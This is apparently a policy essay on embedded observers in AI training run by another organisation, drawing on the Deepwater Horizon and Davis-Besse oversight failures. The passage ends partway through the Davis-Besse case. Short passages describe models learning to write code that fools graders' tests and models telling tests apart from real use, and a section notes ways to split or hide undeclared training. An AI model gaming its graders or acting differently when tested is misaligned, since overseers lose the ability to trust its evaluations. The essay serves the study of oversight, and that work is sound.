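# Embedded observers in AI training run by someone else

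## Who does what in an AI training project, and where an observer could stand

An embedded observer is a person who works inside another organisation's operation to watch it for someone outside it. Oil companies place observers on drilling rigs that other firms run, and governments place them in nuclear power plants, aircraft factories and large banks, and aboard fishing vessels. The practice has barely begun in AI. Those with the most reason to want it depend on a model that someone else trains: an agency that has ordered one, a company that plans to build its products on one, or a state whose treaty partner has promised not to train models above a certain size.

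The US Department of Energy is in something like this position. In July 2026 the department and Arcee AI, an American company that builds open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download), announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company secures the computing power, curates the training data and trains the model. Scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed material, define research tasks, design the evaluations and validate the results. In August the Department of Energy (2026) asked companies and universities to contribute as well. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme, called the model "answerable to the scientists who do it" when the Department of Energy presented the project. Yet the department's people work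 at the start and end of the process, and Arcee's do most of the work in between. Good tests at the end can show that a model fails at a task, but they show much less about why it fails or what else it has learned.

### How a large training run works

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces or changes them, usually on thousands of chips over weeks or months. The Department of Energy lists the parts of Arcee's work in their usual order: data preparation, architecture (the design of the network), pre-training, post-training, evaluation and deployment. Real projects often repeat steps, but this order is accurate enough to show at which steps an observer could be present.

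In data preparation, staff collect text, code and other material, remove duplicates and rubbish, filter out what they do not want the model to learn, and decide how much of each kind of material to include. Much of this happens before the project uses a large cluster of chips.

Pre-training is the longest single computation. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly, and the cycle repeats across the whole dataset. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the expected outward signs of such a run: tens of thousands of specialised chips under a fairly constant load, regular traffic between the machines, and little contact with the internet. A visitor to the data hall would see little change from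 hour to hour. The important decisions are mostly made earlier or show up in the code and the logs.

Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. Engineers fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples, and then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in an artificial setting called an environment, a grader scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A typical environment is a coding exercise with automatic tests. If the grader gives full marks to programs that fool the tests, the model learns to write such programs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, although larger pre-training runs still help. *Send Them In*, Leicht's 2026 proposal for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, traces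 many of the worst risks to institutional decisions such as how to set up a training run or a reinforcement learning environment. An observer who watched only pre-training would miss those environments.

In theory, testing comes next. Testers measure what the model can do and try to make it misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reliable testing before release as harder than it was, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This makes it riskier for a customer to rely on acceptance tests alone, and is probably the best practical reason to have an observer present earlier.

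Companies often use a model internally well before releasing it, to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Leicht points out that a week after users first got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the company revealed that it already had a better model in use internally. An observer whose mandate begins at release would miss this stage.

### Who holds the work, and who holds the records

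In older industries, the operator owns or commissions a project and is responsible for it, and the contractor carries out the work. In Genesis-Science-1, the department is close to being the operator and Arcee the contractor, though both call the project a joint effort. When OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model for its own use, the developer is the operator, and its contractors are the firms that supply data or machines.

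The compute provider owns or runs the data centre. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, notes that the provider may be the developer itself, a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, or the operator of a national supercomputer. Yet another organisation may do the data work. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier Arcee model, lists more than two dozen people from a separate company, DatologyAI, among its contributors. For Genesis-Science-1, Bennet (2026) reported in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that the department set one deadline for outside contributions to pre-training and a later one for fine-tuning, with further rounds about every three months.

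Sometimes the customer controls the site where a model is trained, and the developer's staff are visitors there. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance.

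At the opposite extreme, the customer buys through an intermediary. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains a clause that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency of the US government, issued in September 2026. One firm may develop the model, another host it and a third build it into the product. The firm that signed the contract is responsible for compliance even if it does not control the model, and must give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a model. Such a customer could hardly send anyone to watch training unless every contract along the chain allowed it.

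Each stage produces records, and different parties hold them. The table shows who usually holds which records, though a contract can change this.

| Stage | Who may carry it out | Records | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Developer, data contractor, or a customer with its own material | Datasets, lists of sources, filtering code | Developer and data contractor; the customer for what it supplied |
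| Pre-training | Developer, on a compute provider's machines | Checkpoints, code, settings, training logs | Developer |
| | | Power use, network traffic, hours billed | Compute provider |
| Post-training | Developer, sometimes with contractors who write or grade tasks | Fine-tuning data, environments, graders, further checkpoints | Developer |
| Testing | Developer, customer or outside evaluator | Test questions, results, flagged behaviour | Whoever ran the test, and usually the developer |
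| Internal use | Developer's staff | Usage logs, monitoring alerts, incident reports | Developer |

Heim and colleagues studied the compute provider's role by interviewing providers and reading their privacy policies. Providers already record which hardware a customer rents and for how long, and customers can hardly falsify those records. They also collect telemetry, which is automatically recorded data on the machines' activity, such as power consumption and traffic between nodes. A customer could disguise its work in the telemetry, though this would probably slow the work down. By design, providers normally cannot access the customer's code, data or training settings.

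The developer has more informative material than the provider. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of what outside assessors may receive when an evaluation calls for it: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the researchers responsible. This makes it hard to decide where to place an observer. The provider's records contain little detail but are fairly hard to fake. An observer could answer almost any question with the developer's records, but those belong to the party being observed.

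### Three kinds of observer and five rights of entry

An operator's representative works for the party that commissioned the job and wants it done properly, on time and within budget. That interest makes the representative attentive, but also impatient when a safety check causes delay. A government inspector acts for the public under some legal power and is not waiting for a product. An independent evaluator is an outside specialist with no stake in the finished model. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now work inside Anthropic in this role. But experts worry about this independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

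A person's employer does not determine which kind they are. If the Department of Energy sent a federal scientist to sit with Arcee's engineers, that scientist would be a customer's representative despite being a civil servant. Leicht wants the US government to rely on independent evaluators and keep its own officials out of the laboratories. Leicht argues that the government lacks the expertise, that its agencies are fighting over who runs AI policy, that laboratory staff would stop talking around officials, and that political appointees inside private firms are an intrusion to avoid. Leicht also concedes the risk of capture, in which overseers gradually adopt the outlook of the people they oversee. The rapport that makes evaluators useful may also make them more lenient.

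An observer needs a right of entry, and the most familiar source of one is a contract. A standard clause in US federal supply contracts lets the government inspect and test goods during manufacture as well as before acceptance. Contracts for AI services may give much less access. The duties that Legal 500 describes in the new purchasing clause are mainly to notify, document, hand over and delete, so they give the buyer records but not access to the developer's office. The wording of a contract can also be in doubt. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that four AI companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Pentagon in 2025. One released document includes a request to OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely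 Say No*, OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final contract contains those words, but a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. An observer sent to check that such a model matched its contract would first have to establish which wording was final.

Under a licence, accepting an observer is a condition of being allowed to operate. For example, a company with a licence to run a US nuclear power plant must give resident government inspectors space on the site. A statute can grant entry directly, as banking law does for the examiners whom US supervisors station in the largest banks. Entry by treaty depends on consent between states, and usually on reciprocity. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory while Soviet inspectors lived beside an American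 one.

The remaining route is invitation, which is how METR came to be at Anthropic. The company compared the arrangement with permanent inspectors in banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily routine may well be similar, but the legal footing is different because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, as Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* explains. Leicht would accept an in-between arrangement for now, in which the White House tells the companies what access it wants and they agree because they worry about what would happen if they refused.

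Once an observer has a right of entry, their usefulness depends on what they can see, whether they can understand it, whether they can stop the work, and whom they can tell.

Access to an AI training project does not guarantee an understanding of it. An observer at the data centre may see every power reading but none of the code. One at the developer may have access to the whole code base and still overlook a grader that rewards cheating, because finding the flaw takes someone who has built such graders. For an observer to stop the work, the project needs a hold point, a step that may not begin until a named person has checked the previous one and agreed. Obvious places for one include the start of pre-training and the first internal use of a new model. At present, the compute provider has the most direct means of stopping the work, since it can cut off a customer's access. Heim and colleagues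 rate that power as highly feasible and already in wide use. The evaluators in Leicht's proposal would have no such power and would have to call someone in government who did. An observer may report to an employer, a regulator or the public, and the host may have a say in what is disclosed. Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions of confidential passages before publication.

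### Declared and undeclared work

Observers do two different jobs, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. The easier job is to check that declared work happens as declared. The developer lists the dataset, the number of chips and the dates, and the observer compares the list with the logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger version for treaties, in which data centre operators keep a register of the workloads they run, and a data centre that both sides trust reruns part of a declared computation to confirm that it took place.

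Finding work that nobody declared is harder. One method, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, compares the declared work with the most that the machines could have done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the ceiling is about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the declared runs used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the remaining 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> either went unused or went into something else. Chips rarely run at their full rate, so a gap alone doesn't prove that there was undeclared work, but it gives the observer something to ask about. Automatic checks have a similar limit. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which compares a chip's electrical current with recordings of declared work, gives much the same score to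 hidden training, honest training and computing unrelated to AI. An alarm therefore means only that the work is not on the declared list, and somebody still has to find out what it is.

An observer stationed at a declared site has no direct view of training done elsewhere. A developer could split a run among several compute providers so that none of them sees the whole, or use a data centre that it never declared. People who work at the declared site might know about either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a large violation, and that staff elsewhere in the supply chain could expose an undeclared data centre. People who work alongside an observer could share what they know, provided that they trust the observer and the terms of entry allow the conversation.

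## The oil company's representatives on a contractor's drilling rig

Offshore drilling is perhaps the closest parallel to one company training a model for another. An oil company leases a block of seabed and designs the well, but usually hires other firms to do the physical work. A drilling contractor owns the rig and employs most of the crew. Service companies pump the cement, supply the drilling fluid and monitor the well. The oil company remains the legal operator and keeps a few of its own people on the rig to oversee everyone else.

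On 20 April 2010, BP had representatives aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico owned by the contractor Transocean. That evening they and the crew spent three hours on a safety test and wrongly concluded that the well had passed. Less than two hours later, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well and the rig exploded. Eleven men died, and oil ran into the sea for 87 days. Nobody disputed BP's right to be on the rig, so the case is a good test of how much an operator gains just from having people on board.

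### What the company man may order

The most detailed account is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), which lawyers wrote for the presidential commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Of the 126 people aboard the rig on the day of the blowout, 79 worked for Transocean and only seven for BP. Halliburton, a service company, had designed and pumped the cement. Its subsidiary Sperry Drilling supplied the mudloggers, technicians who monitor data from the well as a second check. Two other oil companies, Anadarko and MOEX, together owned 35% of the well and could follow some of the data from shore.

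BP's senior people on the rig were its two well site leaders, a post the industry calls "company man". They split the day into 12-hour shifts and stayed for several weeks at a time. The mudloggers reported to them, and their office had screens with live data and video. A well site leader could order the crew to start or stop pumping, repeat a test, or put off other jobs during a delicate operation. He also had the final say on whether a test had passed, which made the safety test a hold point under BP's control.

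But the company man could not force the crew to carry on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), Transocean's crew had stop-work authority, meaning they could halt any job they thought unsafe. Randy Ezell, a senior Transocean supervisor, testified that the company man had "the ultimate decision, but we had stop-work authority". The driller, who ran the drilling equipment, could close the well without asking BP, while the mudloggers could only report what they saw.

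BP had representatives aboard under its contract with Transocean. In 2010, federal rules also required the operator and its contractors to have someone on site who represented their interests and could fulfil their responsibilities.

### The test and its readings

The crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well for another rig to complete later. Until then, the weight of the drilling fluid, or mud, had held back the oil and gas. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter. The pressure of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch (psi), is 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its depth in feet. The mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs 8.6, so replacing one with the other down to 8,367 feet would reduce the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 0.052 × 5.4 × 8,367, or 2,350 psi. After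 that, the only barrier inside the well would be the new cement at the bottom.

A negative pressure test exposes the well to this lower pressure while the crew can still reverse it. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe until it has pushed the mud up past the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can close the well. They then close a rubber ring in the preventer around the drill pipe, so that the mud above no longer presses on the well below. They open the top of the drill pipe, let fluid out until the gauge reads zero, close the pipe again and wait. The gauge stays at zero if the cement is sound, but if the pressure climbs or fluid keeps coming out, something is leaking into the well.

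The table gives the readings that the National Commission's team reconstructed. The kill line is a separate, narrower pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer. It and the drill pipe led into the same space, so their pressures should have matched, like the levels in two straws in one glass.

| Time | What the crew did | Pressure in the drill pipe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| About 5:00 p.m. | Let fluid out of the drill pipe, could not get below 260 psi, closed it | Rose to 1,262 psi |
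| About 5:25 p.m. | Tightened the rubber ring, which was leaking, brought the drill pipe to zero, closed it | Rose to 773 psi before the crew released it again |
| About 5:50 p.m. | Let fluid out through the kill line until the drill pipe was near zero | Rose to 1,400 psi over the next 30 to 40 minutes |
| 7:15 to 7:55 p.m. | Opened the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes; nothing flowed | Stayed at 1,400 psi |

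The leaking ring could have explained the first rise in pressure but not the later ones. Donald Vidrine, the well site leader coming on shift, and Bob Kaluza, the one going off, both saw that the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe needed explaining, and they discussed it at length with the crew. Vidrine then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line. When no fluid came out, he accepted the test, although the drill pipe pressure was still 1,400 psi.

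BP's representatives accepted a "bladder effect" as the explanation for the pressure. According to this theory, the heavy mud above the rubber ring was pushing down on it and passing pressure into the well underneath. Every expert the commission's team consulted rejected this. Even if the effect existed, letting the fluid out would have removed the pressure. BP's witnesses attributed the theory to Jason Anderson, the Transocean supervisor on duty, and Kaluza told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so often, it must be real. Anderson died in the explosion and could not give his side. The commission's team found the BP accounts consistent with one another, but the District Court thought the theory more likely started with Kaluza.

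The zero pressure reading on the kill line was probably false. The crew had pumped 454 barrels of a thick buffer fluid between the mud and the seawater, about twice the usual amount. BP had it made from leftover material normally used to plug cracks in rock. BP believed that once the material had been through the well, it could be dumped overboard and would not need costly disposal ashore as hazardous waste. The supplier had warned that it might clog narrow passages. The court found that it had likely blocked the kill line, though the commission's team also considered a closed valve possible.

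### Signs that the crew missed

At 8:02 p.m. the crew began pumping seawater to replace the rest of the mud above the blowout preventer. By about 8:50 the column of fluid was too light to hold back the oil and gas. At almost the same time, Vidrine was on the telephone with Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston. According to BP's notes of an interview with Hafle, he told Vidrine that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. Vidrine replied that he was satisfied with the test, and Hafle did not pursue the matter. The District Court calculated that oil and gas passed the blowout preventer 36 minutes after the call. To repeat the test, the crew would first have stopped the pumps and closed the preventer, and that alone would have secured the well.

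From 9:01 the pressure in the drill pipe rose by 100 psi in seven minutes, when it should have been falling. The crew then stopped the pumps to check whether the returning fluid was clean enough to go overboard. The pressure rose another 246 psi, although it should not have risen at all with the pumps off. The court thought that a competent person might have missed the first rise, while the National Commission's team thought that anyone who saw it should have looked into it. Both held that the second rise deserved investigation. Vidrine ordered pumping to resume at 9:14 and returned to his office to do paperwork.

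At about 9:30 the crew noticed a strange difference between two gauges and stopped the pumps. Transocean's policy was to close the well first and work out the cause afterwards. The crew instead spent about ten minutes trying to understand the readings, and told neither Vidrine nor the mudlogger. Mud was spilling onto the rig floor soon after 9:40, and the gas exploded at 9:49.

Other work on the rig made the records harder to read than usual. An unwanted flow into a well usually shows up as more fluid coming out than going in. If the crew draws fluid from a set of tanks and returns it to the same tanks, a rising level reveals the flow. That evening they pumped seawater straight from the sea, so someone had to calculate the balance by hand, and the commission's team found no evidence that anyone did. At 8:59 the crew slowed the pumps, which should have reduced the flow coming back, but they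 were also emptying a small tank past the same meter, and the reading went up. Crane work rocked the rig and made the readings more erratic. From about 9:10 the returning fluid went overboard and bypassed the mudloggers' flow meter and gas sensors.

Nobody was hiding anything. These were ordinary jobs, and some could have waited. The court blamed BP for allowing them to go on together, since its well site leaders decided which jobs could overlap. They could have kept the records readable but did not. An observer in AI training might have a similar problem if engineers changed the data, the code and the monitoring during the same week, because a fault in the logs would then have several innocent explanations.

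### Why presence did not bring detection

The standard for passing the test was common knowledge in the trade, but nobody had written it down for this well. Experts at the trial agreed that the industry knew the pressure must stay at zero. The National Commission's team stressed that neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure, and that the written plan for the well gave no expected pressures, no criterion for passing and no instructions in case of failure. One version of the plan said only to conduct the test. Kaluza, Vidrine and the BP engineer who drafted the plan all described success in terms of flow and left out pressure. A line in the plan requiring zero on both gauges would have made it much harder to explain away the 1,400 psi.

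Part of the problem was that Kaluza spent much of the preparation in his office, working on the next job, and may have missed the earliest odd readings. Another BP well site leader told investigators that he stayed on the rig floor from the start of preparations until he had signed off the test. Having more people in the room did not keep the test from going wrong either. A party of visiting BP and Transocean executives passed through the drillers' cabin during the test, and one of them, from Transocean, noticed that the crew seemed confused and asked two senior colleagues to stay and help.

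Like the people they were watching, BP's representatives wanted to finish a difficult well and move the rig to its next job. The commission's team described a tendency to lose focus at the end of a well, but it is uncertain how much this affected the reading of the test. The District Court found that BP had made some decisions for profit, including the choice of buffer fluid, but it also found that Transocean's crew took the test seriously. It seems likely that everyone began by assuming the cement was good, and that nobody in the room had a reason to hope for a failed test. Simple haste seems less likely, because the discussion lasted three hours.

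BP's well site leaders could ask for help from shore, but BP did not require them to report the result of the test to Houston before going on. Its offices there had a room with live data from the rig, but staff mostly used the room for meetings. Nobody monitored the data for signs of a leak, so it did not give BP a second check. Anadarko and MOEX had access to the same data and apparently used it to study the geology. Transocean's separate data system did not transmit to shore at all, and its records sank with the rig.

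Transocean later argued that its crew were tradesmen who could not be expected to interpret a complicated test, but BP's well site leaders had trusted the crew's long experience. Each side could treat the other's agreement as confirmation, and the commission's team thought the wish for consensus had probably blurred who was responsible. Other contractors also deferred to BP. A technician from one summed up the attitude as "we do what the company man requests". Everyone on the crew had the authority to stop work, but using it took the confidence to contradict both the client and their own supervisor. An agency's scientist among a developer's engineers could easily end up in Kaluza's position, accepting an explanation because the people who gave it had seen many more training runs.

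### How the court divided the fault

In September 2014, the judge found BP grossly negligent and Transocean and Halliburton negligent. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton (AFP, 2014). BP asked him to amend the findings or hold a new trial, and he refused that November (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015).

BP bore more of the blame for the test because it had designed the procedure, had final authority over the result and had engineers ashore who could have helped. Transocean shared the blame because its crew had agreed with the result and later failed to close the well when the pressures became alarming. A contractor with the right to stop work therefore could not escape liability by pointing out that the client had approved.

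For an operator thinking of sending observers, the court's reasoning about what BP's employees knew may matter more than the percentages of fault. The District Court found Vidrine and Hafle reckless because they knew of facts that should have made them stop. It then held BP liable for the higher pollution penalties without requiring proof that senior management had approved their conduct. BP could not plead ignorance, as a company with nobody on the rig might have, because its own representative had seen the gauge.

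BP's internal investigation shows why a report controlled by an observer's employer may be unreliable. The published report said there was no evidence that anyone on the rig had consulted outsiders about the odd pressure, although BP's investigators knew about the call to Hafle. The judge called the statement false and inferred that the investigators had left out the call to avoid further blame.

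### The rules since 2010

At the time of the accident, federal rules did not require a negative pressure test. They now require one for wells of this type, and the operator must submit its procedure and its criteria for success to the regulator beforehand and investigate at once if there is any sign of failure. A 2013 rule requires operators to give everyone on a rig the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, and to make clear who has ultimate authority over the work. The written criteria probably address the Macondo failure more directly than the stop-work rule, because Transocean's crew already had the authority to stop work and saw no reason to use it.

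The *Regulatory Tracker* maintained by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP) describes a broader 2016 rule that put into effect recommendations from several of the investigations and covered well design, cementing, blowout preventers and real-time monitoring. The federal regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), revised the rule in 2019 and again in 2023. BSEE's inspectors visit rigs but do not live on them, whereas US nuclear power plants have permanent government inspectors.

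In its July 2025 agenda, BSEE (2025) planned to revise the 2023 rule again and update the audits of operators' safety management systems. It published the proposed revision in February 2026. The proposal would give operators 120 days, up from 90, to begin investigating a blowout preventer failure. It would also clarify what records they must keep on the qualifications of the independent specialists who check such equipment. BSEE (2026) told tribal nations that the proposal would not change the operating requirements for blowout preventers or limit the bureau's oversight of those specialists.

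Accident counts are a poor way to judge whether the rules have helped. A 2001 study that the National Commission's team cites covered 48 unwanted flows into deepwater wells in the Gulf, and only one happened while a crew was abandoning a well, so a decade without another Macondo could easily be luck. A better measure would be how often crews now declare a test failed and start again.

### Failures that leave no record

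Investigators study wells that blow out, so they don't write reports about the times a representative makes a crew repeat a doubtful test and the well holds. Judging representatives by Macondo may therefore greatly understate what they achieve.

The Macondo files contain some support for this view. On 12 April the BP engineer planning the end of the job circulated a draft without a negative pressure test. Ronnie Sepulvado, an experienced BP well site leader on the rig, told him the next day that they needed one. On 20 April Kaluza left the test out again when he briefed the crew, and Transocean's manager on the rig had him add it. These two corrections are public only because the well later blew out and investigators read the emails and questioned the survivors. There must have been many like them on wells that caused no trouble, though nobody can say how many. It would help to compare rigs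 with and without a representative, but the rules required a representative.

Sepulvado had worked on the Deepwater Horizon since 2001. Before the final test he left for a training course, and BP sent Kaluza, who had never been a well site leader on that rig, without putting the change through its formal review. So a representative's value probably depends a good deal on the person. It also depends on the kind of error. Sepulvado and the Transocean manager both noticed a missing step in a plan, which an experienced reader can do in minutes. The 1,400 psi was visible, and Vidrine was worried enough to keep asking about it, but to act on that worry he would have had to reject an explanation that everyone around him accepted.

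## Government inspectors resident at nuclear power plants

A resident inspector is a government inspector permanently assigned to one site or company. Unlike BP's representatives on the Deepwater Horizon, who worked for a company that wanted the well finished, resident inspectors have no commercial interest in the work they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees civilian reactors, assigns at least two to every operating nuclear power plant. They can go almost anywhere on the site, they stay for years, and the plant's owner cannot remove them. Yet in March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel head of the reactor vessel, and the residents had known about most of the symptoms for years.

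### How the programme grew

The NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in June 1974. According to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the agency posted two inspectors where they could cover four reactor sites between them. The NRC's commissioners approved a permanent programme after a study in 1977, and the first 20 residents started in 1978. The NRC says the programme aims to increase its knowledge of conditions at the plants, check independently on staff and equipment, and improve its response to incidents.

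In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident at first slowed the resident inspector programme, because the NRC diverted people to respond to the accident. NRC staffing figures show 40 resident inspectors in place that September, against a target of 49. The agency then planned to have 157 at 86 sites, including construction sites and fuel plants, by the end of the 1980 fiscal year. Every operating nuclear plant had residents by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In 2022 the agency had about 150 resident inspectors.

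The inspectors' right of entry comes with the plant's licence. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the licence holder to give inspectors a rent-free office for their exclusive use, with heat, light and cleaning. FindLaw's copy of the rule gives 250 square feet as a guide to the office's size. The rule also gives inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have identified themselves and complied with the security and radiation controls.

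On an ordinary day a resident visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook, walks through parts of the plant and watches a test or a repair. Residents also review the plant's own problem reports and talk to employees, who can bring them safety complaints. Some inspections take place at night or at weekends.

The NRC tries to limit capture by restricting resident inspectors' social ties to plant staff and their time at each plant. Inspectors usually live near the plant, but the agency discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, and they must disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. Nobody may stay at one plant for more than seven years. A departing inspector takes away years of knowledge about which pumps leak and whose explanations to trust. Rotation also applies only to the people on site, not to the managers who decide what to do about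 their reports.

Residents report to a branch chief in one of the NRC's regional offices. The regions also send specialists in engineering, radiation protection, security, emergency planning and operator training. Until 2026 the largest visits were engineering inspections. Over four years, a plant could expect one full-team inspection of about 490 hours and three narrower ones of 210 hours each, an average of 280 hours a year.

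### Choosing what to inspect

In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) told the commissioners that the whole routine inspection programme took about 2,018 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site before the recent cuts. That is roughly one person's working year, shared among the resident inspectors and all the visiting specialists. They can examine only a small sample of what happens at the plant.

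The NRC directs more inspection to systems whose failure would add more to the chance of reactor core damage, as estimated by engineers. A written procedure for each subject sets a minimum and maximum number of samples, and the inspectors choose which pumps, rooms or repairs to examine. The fire protection procedure called for 16 to 24 samples because fires inside the plant contribute heavily to the estimated risk.

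Inspectors also choose items to check from the plant's own list of problems. Employees are supposed to write a condition report whenever they notice something wrong, and a plant can produce thousands a year. Residents look through these daily. A visiting team used to check every two years that the plant was finding and fixing its problems, and it followed up a few of the reports. The method depends on employees writing reports honestly and carefully, and on inspectors recognising what the reports mean.

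Since 2000 the NRC has graded inspectors' findings by colour. Green means very low safety significance, and White, Yellow and Red are progressively worse. Problems below Green count as minor, and inspectors normally leave them out of their published reports. Anything above Green brings extra inspections. Plants also report numerical indicators, such as how fast water leaks from the reactor's cooling system, and a bad enough number also brings extra inspections.

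### The hole at Davis-Besse

The cooling water at Davis-Besse, as in other reactors of its type, contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes, turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry acid crystals do little harm to steel, but wet acid can corrode it quickly. One of the nozzles at Davis-Besse had a long crack.

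On 5 March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers were repairing that nozzle when it tipped sideways. They examined the metal around it and found a cavity of about 20 to 30 square inches. The acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of carbon steel, leaving only the vessel's thin stainless steel lining, which was never meant to hold the pressure. The lining held, but if it had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its cooling water.

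The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed later that year, concluded that the event was preventable. The task force interviewed the inspectors and their managers and reviewed the plant's records. The table summarises the main signs and how plant staff explained them.

| Sign | What happened | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from an unknown source | Rose from under 0.1 gallons a minute to a peak of 0.8, then stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 from May 1999 | Altered pipework on a relief valve caused the peak; the rate was always below the legal limit |
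| Acid on the air coolers | Staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and 11 more times by February 2002 | The relief valve, and leaking flanges above the reactor head |
| Clogged filters in the radiation monitors | Staff had changed them monthly; from late 1998 the interval ranged from a day to two weeks. Rust appeared in May 1999 | Same as for the coolers; nobody found the source of the rust |
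| Acid on the reactor head | Staff found it in the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Leaking flanges |

Neither explanation fit the evidence well. The relief valve released steam, which carries much less boric acid than the water does. Plant staff inspected the flanges in 1999 and found no leaks, but many of their colleagues still blamed the flanges. As with the "bladder effect" on the Deepwater Horizon, people kept believing an explanation because experienced colleagues repeated it and nobody made them test it.

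The residents discussed the leak or its effects in five reports in a row, from February to September 1999. In the last, they wrote that the source of the rust was still unknown and that the plant planned a thorough search during its next refuelling. The task force found no record that any inspector checked on that search. Plant staff carried out only routine inspections, although their own action plan required more.

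The best chance came in April 2000, when refuelling began and plant staff wrote *Condition Report No 2000-0782* (2000) about the reactor head. They described red-brown deposits, up to an inch and a half thick in one place, estimated the total at 15 gallons, and attached photographs. The colour was a known sign of corroding steel. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) reproduces a photograph of rust and acid on the head. According to the caption, the resident inspector was shown it during that shutdown.

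The senior resident told the task force that he knew about deposits on the head, but remembered only a small amount of white crystals and was not sure which report he had read. He neither followed the matter up nor told his supervisor, because he trusted the staff to deal with the deposits. He had some reason to trust them. The year before, he had carried out a special inspection after acid corroded a valve at the same plant, and he had formed a good opinion of the plant's programme for controlling such corrosion. But the staff stopped cleaning the head before they had removed all the acid, partly to keep to the schedule.

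According to the NRC task force, someone needed three facts to work out that the nozzles were leaking. Water had been escaping for years from a source nobody could find, carbon steel was corroding somewhere, and the flanges could not account for the acid on the head. The resident inspectors probably knew all three facts by the spring of 2000, but had not concluded from them that the nozzles were leaking.

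### Where the information stopped

Much of what the residents saw reached the regional office. For about three years, their branch chief recorded the cleaning of the coolers and the changing of the filters in a daily logbook. The chief normally raised such matters at the region's daily staff meeting, which senior managers attended. Most of those managers told the task force that they could not remember hearing about the coolers or filters. An official at headquarters who joined the daily calls in 1999 remembered, but had assumed that the region was watching the plant's efforts.

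The NRC's internal investigator, the Inspector General, put more weight on communication. Bell (2004) reports in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that the resident told a regional manager about adverse conditions, but the manager did not tell other managers. This seems to conflict with the task force's account that a senior resident told nobody. The resident probably reported the symptoms of the leak, which are in the logbook, but not the deposits on the head. Bell also found that headquarters had not told the regions what it required of plants on leaks and acid corrosion. Bell thought the inspectors would have recognised the importance of the condition report and alerted the region if they had known these requirements.

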